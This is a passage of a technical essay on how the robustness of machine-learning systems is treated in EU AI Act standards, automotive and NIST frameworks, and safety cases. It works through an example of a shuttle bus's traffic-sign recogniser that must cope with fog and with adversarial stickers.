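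The cybersecurity standard is well ahead of the one on robustness. Its draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. Robustness and accuracy originally shared a draft. Its comment period closed in January 2026, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue. Accuracy now has a separate draft, as StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows. For robustness, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a German project page, gives a start date of 4 August 2026. A month earlier, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reviewed progress on the European AI standards and did not list one on robustness.

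The reorganisation has left some guidance out of date. AESIA's *Robustness guideline*, a non-binding guide from Spain's AI agency, cites the joint draft as a key technical reference, but StandICT.eu now lists that draft's number, prEN 18229-2, for a document on transparency.

The first standard to be finished covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates its approval to June, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. The robustness standard could move faster than usual, because CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary rule that lets AI standards skip the final vote if the consultation goes well. Comments from the consultation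 then have to wait for the next version. Even so, the robustness project started only 16 months before the first deadline. For some time, providers may have official criteria for testing a system against adversarial examples but not under ordinary disturbances.

### Road vehicles and the American framework

International car industry standards also divide hazards by cause. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car is broken, such as when a camera system can't recognise a sign in fog. It excludes faults, which ISO 26262 covers, and cybersecurity threats. But it includes driver misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee, so not every deliberate act is a security matter. ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers the cybersecurity of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including their interfaces.

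A sticker that someone designed to hide a stop sign from cars is outside ISO 21448. It fits best under ISO/SAE 21434 because the attacker exploits the car's camera, even though the sticker is on the road. If peeling paint had the same effect, the failure would fall under ISO 21448.

The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on the safety of AI in road vehicles, depends less on the cause of a failure. It covers unsafe behaviour that results from inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI components. A network that misreads a sign has produced an inadequate output whether an attacker put a sticker on the sign or its paint is peeling. On that reading, the network's weakness is a safety matter under the standard in both cases, though measures against an attacker still belong to cybersecurity.

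The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates attacks from natural disturbances differently in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). The framework treats robustness, meaning steady performance under a variety of circumstances, as part of being "valid and reliable", and has a separate category called "secure and resilient". A resilient system withstands unexpected events, changes in its environment and adversarial use. Security includes resilience and adds protection against attacks, and common security concerns include adversarial examples. An unexpected snowfall and an attack can therefore both test a system's resilience under the NIST framework, whereas Article 15 would cover them in different paragraphs.

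### Choosing disturbances by context

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that the AI Act leaves robustness underspecified. The Act gives no metrics or thresholds, and the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted by then was a general overview of methods for neural networks. They expect future standards to remain too general, because the planned ones are meant to apply across all sectors.

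They propose that providers start by asking two questions. The first is which part of a system's performance has to stay stable. A video filter for children, for example, should let almost nothing harmful through, even if it also blocks some harmless videos. The second question is which disturbances the system has to withstand, which depends on the use, the data and the type of model. Images can be blurred or affected by bad weather, while text can contain typing errors. Resistance to attack is crucial for a self-driving car but may not matter to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus.

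Tamponi and colleagues illustrate this with two studies of networks that detect disease in medical images. In the first, on kidney cancer in tissue slides, researchers tested the network with six kinds of attack at three strengths each. In the second, on tuberculosis, researchers trained a network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both studies compared how well the network separated positive from negative cases before and after the attack or the switch to American X-rays. Tamponi and colleagues say the tests differ because manipulation is a plausible risk in digital pathology, while the X-ray network has to cope with a new population.

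The comparison shows what two research teams chose to test, but their systems may have needed other tests too. Tissue slides also vary between hospitals, and some models lose accuracy at a new hospital, as on Camelyon17. Attacks alone would not measure that loss. The kidney study did use training and test slides from different sources, but the comparison lists only attacks as the study's disturbances. A plausible attacker justifies adding a security test, but a test on images from a new hospital is still needed.

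Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards with shared terms and principles, supplemented by detailed standards for each domain. Each domain would have a list of possible disturbances, with their causes and remedies. The standards bodies would maintain a collection of recommended tests, to which providers could contribute. This could make it harder for a provider to test only the disturbances that its system handles well. Tamponi and colleagues acknowledge that no list can cover every risk.

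### The same test under two headings

None of these texts fully settles whether a computed perturbation is a security test or a measure of robustness. The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, has a section on adversarial testing that covers the choice of relevant attacks and assumptions about what the attacker knows. *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* (2025), a draft on statistical tests of robustness, also has a section on measuring adversarial robustness. A developer could run PGD on the same images with the same perturbation budget and report the result under either standard. Tamponi and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 25059, an earlier standard on the quality of AI systems, also lists adversarial data together with environmental conditions.

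The draft cybersecurity standard defines an adversarial example as any input that differs slightly from a typical or expected one and makes the system behave in a very different and unwanted way. This definition doesn't require an attacker, so an unaltered video frame could meet it if a network misreads that frame but reads the neighbouring ones correctly. The researchers who test for consistency shift count exactly such errors and classify them as natural.

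The ISO/IEC draft mainly distinguishes conditions inside a system's intended domain from those outside it. In its example of a speech recogniser designed for German as spoken in Germany, background noise is a test within the domain and Austrian German is a test outside it. Under the draft, developers must describe the domain and the disturbances the system is likely to meet, and set thresholds for acceptable performance. They must then test the disturbances separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. A computed perturbation is hard to classify under this scheme because it can change an ordinary recording very little, yet produce a sound that might practically never occur without an attacker.

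The meaning of a result depends partly on whether it is classed as security or robustness. Tadessa and colleagues, for example, measured the accuracy of an American traffic sign network under attack. As a security result, this figure shows what an attacker who knows every parameter of the network can do, so its importance depends on whether anyone could get that knowledge and alter the pixels. The same figure, read as a robustness result, shows how sensitive the network is to small changes, which matters more or less depending on whether similar changes occur in use. Neither reading gives the network's accuracy in fog, and a safety case has to state which claim the figure supports.

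The line between attacks and natural disturbances is just as unclear for some unaltered inputs. An error caused by a foggy photograph that reaches a classifier by chance falls under paragraph 4 of Article 15, but paragraph 5 seems to apply if someone submits the same photograph because they expect the classifier to get it wrong, as in the test set attack. Testing the classifier on ordinary foggy photographs can reveal the weakness in both cases, but it can't show how often an attacker would exploit it.

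## What adversarial evidence can support in a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this shuttle bus reads traffic signs safely on its route", and backs it with evidence, such as test results. The argument explains why the evidence shows that the claim is true. The context specifies what the claim covers, including the software version, the streets and the weather. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) also uses side claims, which state the argument's assumptions and need their own support. An adversarial accuracy of 46% is evidence, but whether it supports a claim about fog depends on which side claims the developer would have to add and whether anyone can support them.

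*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for stricter safety cases, calls for arguments that are deductive wherever possible, so that true premises guarantee a true claim. It also calls for the case to record its defeaters, which are reasons for doubt. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a film of the bus running a stop sign. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the claim without showing that it is false, such as the discovery that all the test images date from July. *Defeater Cards* (2026) lists a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the claim as one example of a defeater. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), developers must refute a defeater, mitigate it or accept what remains as a residual risk.

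*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a process and a set of argument patterns for machine-learning components. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies them to a pedestrian-detecting emergency brake and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that the safety requirements in AMLAS always concern performance and robustness. A developer who follows AMLAS therefore needs some kind of robustness evidence, and may be tempted to use an attack score.

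### Four uses of an adversarial result

An adversarial example can serve as a counterexample in a safety case. Suppose the case claims that changes too small for people to notice never alter the image recogniser's answer. One successful attack using such a change refutes this, however many tests the recogniser has passed, and the developer should replace "never" with a rate. But the refuted claim covers every possible small change, including those that only an attacker would make. The attack counts against a claim about ordinary operation only if ordinary causes also produce the error. Testers can check this by recording the camera's noise, adding many samples of it to the original image and counting how often the error recurs.

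**As a certificate for measured disturbances.** A certificate does support a claim about sensor noise or compression if the disturbance lies within the certified radius. In that case

error rate ≤ (1 − certified accuracy) + share of disturbances outside the radius

A safety case based on certified accuracy also needs evidence of how large the disturbances are, which developers can get from measurements on the camera in use. For example, if certified accuracy is 99.5% and 0.2% of disturbances exceed the certified radius, the error rate is at most 0.7%. The best certified accuracies on photographs are much lower than that, so few developers can use this argument for a demanding claim. Developers also have to estimate certified accuracy from a sample of labelled images, although the certificate means they don't have to test many noisy copies of each one.

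Adversarial evidence can serve as a diagnostic. If attacks often make a classifier read a 30 sign as an 80, testers might photograph faded and dirty 30 signs to see whether it makes the same mistake. The photographs directly test whether attacks and ordinary wear expose the same weakness. If they don't, the developer has wasted some effort but has not made an unsafe claim. Dong and colleagues distinguish this sort of debug testing, which looks for as many errors as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates how often errors occur. A developer who fixes the errors found in debug testing still needs a separate sample to estimate the remaining error rate.

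Using adversarial accuracy as a proxy for accuracy in fog or new places requires a measured relationship between the two, for models like the one in question and with standard accuracy taken into account. Establishing that relationship would require testing many models on images from those conditions, and anyone who had the images could test the model in question on them directly. Existing results also count against such a relationship, because adversarial training often lowers accuracy in simulated fog, and robustness to attacks has almost no correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

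### The case for including attack results anyway

One good reason to mention attacks even in a claim about ordinary operation is that a test set is small compared with years of use. If a fleet reads ten million signs a day and misreads one in 100,000, it makes 100 mistakes a day, yet a test on 10,000 signs would probably find none. An attack shows that errors exist close to ordinary images, and rare natural inputs may trigger them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, consider reliability models unconvincing if they leave robustness out.

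Knowing that an error exists does not tell us how often errors occur. Dong and colleagues tried to verify two ordinary networks, each around a single test image, and the verifier could not rule out errors for either one. They then estimated that the share of random changes to the image that cause an error was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ for a handwritten digit and 42% for a CIFAR-10 photograph. These rates differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁷, but the verification result was the same for both.

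The second argument is that a brittle model deserves less trust, which is reasonable if the safety case relies on an explanation of how the model works. If a developer argues that the recogniser is safe because it reads the numerals, and an invisible change makes it read 30 as 80, the explanation is in doubt. The safety case should record this as an undercutting defeater. But nobody knows how much less trust the model deserves, and trusting brittle models less could mislead a developer who is choosing between models, since Li and colleagues found brittle networks that did better on shifted images than a much more robust one. The best response to the doubt is a larger or more varied test under ordinary conditions.

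### Reliability models that weight failures by use

Zhao, Huang and colleagues made the most direct attempt to get from local robustness to ordinary reliability, and Dong and colleagues extended it. They estimate λ, the probability that a classifier gets the next input in operation wrong:

λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ · λᵢ

The sum runs over small cells into which they divide the input space. Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong. The calculation has four steps:

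1. Find the smallest distance between images with different labels, and make the cells small enough that each should contain only one correct label.
2. Estimate each Opᵢ from data that represent the operational profile.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count the errors to estimate λᵢ.
4. Add up the products, and combine the uncertainties into an upper bound on λ.

Dong and colleagues show this on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The plain average of the λᵢ was 0.30%, but the weighted sum was 0.49%, because errors clustered near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also most common.

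The space of possible images has far too many cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues use a neural network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers and estimate the profile in that smaller space. They then convert points from that space back into images, surround each image with a ball of small pixel changes, and test a random sample of the balls.

The method depends on seven assumptions, which Dong and colleagues state openly. Three concern labels:

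- A minimum distance separates real images with different labels, and the data are good enough to estimate it.
- All inputs in a sufficiently small cell have the same label.
- The classifier does better than random guessing in every cell.

Fog makes the first of these harder to satisfy. If it reduces contrast to a tenth, the pixel differences between a 30 and an 80 also shrink to a tenth, so the cells would have to be smaller too. The third matters because most cells contain no data, and the method labels them by a majority vote of the classifier's own answers. A cell that the classifier consistently gets wrong therefore counts as almost free of errors. This may help explain why the estimate for the square was 0.49% when the ordinary test error was 1.8%, even though both figures estimate the same probability if the test points follow the profile.

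Two assumptions are about use. One is that the collected data follow the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in use, and the other is that inputs within a cell are uniformly distributed. Training data often violate the first, since developers tend to collect similar numbers of images for each class. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) shows how much the profile can affect accuracy. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions resemble the first test nine times out of ten would see about 87% correct answers, while a user with the opposite mix would see about 59%.

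The image version may also count the profile twice. If the collected images already follow the profile, common conditions supply more of the sampled balls, and the method then also gives each of those balls more weight. For example, if 10% of images show fog and each has a ninth of the estimated density of a clear image, fog's share of the total weight would fall from 10% to about 1%.

The last two assumptions are statistical. One is that the estimates for different cells are independent, which Dong and colleagues admit is hard to justify. The other, which applies only to the image version, is that nearly all the uncertainty comes from testing a sample of balls.

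In principle, a certificate could replace the sampling in step 3 by proving that a cell contains no errors, but it would have to cover the whole cell. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, an l∞ certificate that reaches 99% of the way to the edge of a cell covers only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the cell's volume.

The assumption about inputs within a cell can decide which of two networks looks more reliable. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the ordinary test error from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered the estimated λ from 31.5% to 9.7%. The estimate assumes that colour values in operation vary uniformly by up to about 25 steps out of 255. If the camera added much less noise than that, the network without adversarial training could well be more reliable.

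*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar reversal. Its noise score is the share of random changes that leave the answer correct, averaged over images that the network classifies correctly without noise. Multiplying this score by clean accuracy roughly estimates overall accuracy in noise. The table gives these estimates for three CIFAR-10 networks and two sizes of uniform noise.

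| Training | Clean accuracy | Noise score, changes up to 0.03 | Overall accuracy | Noise score, changes up to 0.1 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 61.7% | 58.5% |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 93.3% | 82.3% | 77.5% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 99.6% | 83.5% | 96.6% | 81.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally improves robustness to random noise more than methods designed for that purpose. This is true by their noise score, but in the weaker noise the adversarially trained network would make more than twice as many errors as either of the other two networks.

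Even a perfect estimate of λ describes only the classifier, not the whole vehicle. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, associates adversarial robustness with a system's security, and robustness to random changes with its safety. To use robustness to random changes in a safety claim, developers must take the distribution of changes from the operational profile, derive their size from the system's specification, and count the errors that matter to the system. Zhao considers how to do this rigorously an open research question.

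A safety case that uses these models still needs foggy images. Small pixel changes to a clear photograph never turn it into a foggy one, so the calculation accounts for fog only if the collected data contain it.

### A traffic-sign recogniser in fog

In this example, a shuttle bus drives on city streets, including in fog when visibility is at least 100 metres. It has a camera, a sign recogniser and a map that lists the signs on its route. The probabilities, percentages and test conditions are invented, but the sample sizes are calculated from them.

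Dong and colleagues recommend starting with the hazards of the whole system. Engineers list the ways it could depart from its intended behaviour, then draw a fault tree, which shows how component failures combine to cause an accident. Suppose the operator accepts that the bus may ignore one in ten million of the signs it encounters in fog. The bus ignores a sign only if the recogniser misreads it and the map fails to correct the error, and suppose the map fails one time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the recogniser can misread at most one sign in 10,000 in fog.

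The weather branch of the safety case then claims that the misreading rate in fog is below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of reading n independent signs without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/10,000, this chance falls to 5% when

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

The developer therefore needs the recogniser to read about 30,000 signs in fog without a mistake. If it misreads one, the requirement rises to about 47,400. To have a good chance of passing, the recogniser's true error rate must be much lower than the claimed rate. With a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, it would read 30,000 signs without a mistake only 22% of the time. For a 90% chance, the true error rate would have to be about 1 in 280,000.

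The samples also have to be independent. Dong and colleagues count one input for each object, when it first appears in the camera's view. Thirty thousand video frames of a few hundred signs would not be thirty thousand independent samples, and even images of different signs are not independent if they were all taken in the same fog on one morning.

The fog in the sample must also match the fog on the route. Suppose the recogniser misreads 1 sign in 50,000 in light fog and 1 in 4,000 in dense fog. If 80% of the fog is light, the overall rate is about 1 in 15,000 and the claim is true. On a route where half the fog is dense, the rate is about 1 in 7,400 and the claim is false. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) offers a way to organise such evidence by grouping similar images and estimating reliability for each group. It also proposes a monitor to use while the vehicle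 is driving.

Simulated fog could provide many of the samples, but the safety case would then need a side claim that the simulation is realistic enough. Dong and colleagues would accept simulation if its realism can be justified, it covers enough scenarios, and it is checked with some real-world tests.

An attack score can't replace these samples, because the calculation doesn't use adversarial accuracy. A statistician could use adversarial accuracy as prior information, but only if its relationship with errors in fog were known extremely precisely, because an uncertainty of half a percentage point in the predicted error rate is 50 times the allowed rate of 1 in 10,000.

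The claim in the attack branch is instead that someone who knows the network and can put stickers on signs, but has no access to the bus's computers, can't make the bus run a stop sign. The evidence includes a review of who could get access to the computers, and tests in which experts redesign their stickers after each failure. The tests should use the whole bus, since a bus that remembers signs can withstand a sticker that works on single images. The developer might require that a team spend six weeks looking for a working sticker without finding one. This would measure how hard an attack is, but not how often one will happen.

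Such a branch is never really finished. Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, sketch one for language models in which engineers attach counterclaims, or defeaters, to the argument and keep refining the defences. For example, they adjust a filter for characters that tend to trigger bad answers as they test more combinations. For the bus, a newly published sticker attack would be a defeater until the developer has tested it.

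### Keeping the threat models apart

In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) define an attack as any input that may lead to unintended output, even by accident, because a user's motive is often unclear. This definition makes sense for designing a filter, which has to stop a harmful answer whatever the user intended. But it makes a single failure rate hard to interpret, because the rate depends on the proportion of ordinary questions to optimised attacks in the test.

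A division by intent alone is also too coarse, because two attackers can differ from each other as much as either differs from fog. The table lists four threat models for the bus, again with invented limits and criteria.

| | Fog | Sensor noise | Stickers on signs | Altered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Weather | The camera's electronics | A person in the street | An intruder in the bus's computers |
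| Intent | None | None | Make the bus miss a stop sign | Cause any misreading |
| Adaptation | None, but the mix of fog can change | None, but the camera ages | New stickers after each failure | A new change for every frame |
| Starting input | Signs as the bus meets them | Signs as the bus meets them | One stop sign of the attacker's choice | Any frame from the camera |
| Permitted changes | Any fog with at least 100 m visibility | Noise measured on this camera | Stickers on up to a fifth of the sign | Any; a budget of 8/255 covers only subtle changes |
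| Metric | Misreadings per sign | Misreadings per sign, or the bound from a certificate | Expert time needed to find a sticker that works | Ways into the computers; adversarial accuracy as a secondary measure |
| Acceptance criterion | Below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence | Below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence | No success in six weeks of tests on the whole bus | No known way to write to the camera feed |

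The last column shows why a good score under PGD may add little even to the attack branch. An intruder who can write to the camera feed can replace the whole picture, so most of the protection has to come from keeping intruders out.

### Where the branches meet

Adversarial attacks and natural distribution shift can cause the same hazard, even if a safety case needs separate evidence for each. A self-driving bus might run a stop sign because fog or a sticker hid it, so both causes belong in the same fault tree, even though the EU's AI Act covers them in different paragraphs. A safe response, such as slowing down when the camera and the map disagree, can protect against both.

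The calculations in the tree may not carry over to attacks. The allowance of 1 in 10,000 for the recogniser assumes that the recogniser and the map fail independently. That is plausible for fog, which doesn't affect the map, but an attacker could tamper with both or choose a junction where the map is out of date. Attackers can also wait for fog, which tends to lower adversarial accuracy, so the sticker tests should include foggy days.

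Defences also connect the branches. Dong and colleagues trained a sign detector for a small wheeled robot with and without adversarial training. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more signs with fewer false alarms. Adversarial training lowered the mean over five kinds of sign from 0.99 to 0.80. Average precision hardly changed for cross signs, but it fell from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. They warn that such a large loss can make a system less reliable overall, although adversarial training improved estimated reliability in their simulated underwater vehicle.

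If the bus's developer adds adversarial training to satisfy the attack branch, the results on the 30,000 foggy signs no longer support the weather claim, because they came from the old recogniser. This is true even if average accuracy has barely changed. How often attacks occur determines whether the trade-off is worthwhile overall, but the weather claim still needs new evidence. The developer can test the new version on the same recorded images, as long as nobody used them for training or to choose between versions. If 20 versions each misread exactly 1 sign in 10,000, each would have a 5% chance of reading all 30,000 correctly, and if their errors were unrelated, the chance that at least one did so would be 64%.

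A defence outside the recogniser avoids some of this. A separate sticker detector that slows the bus doesn't change the recogniser's parameters, so its misreading rate in fog stays the same. The developer would still have to measure how often the detector mistakes a patch of fog for a sticker, and check that slowing down in fog is safe when other vehicles are close behind.
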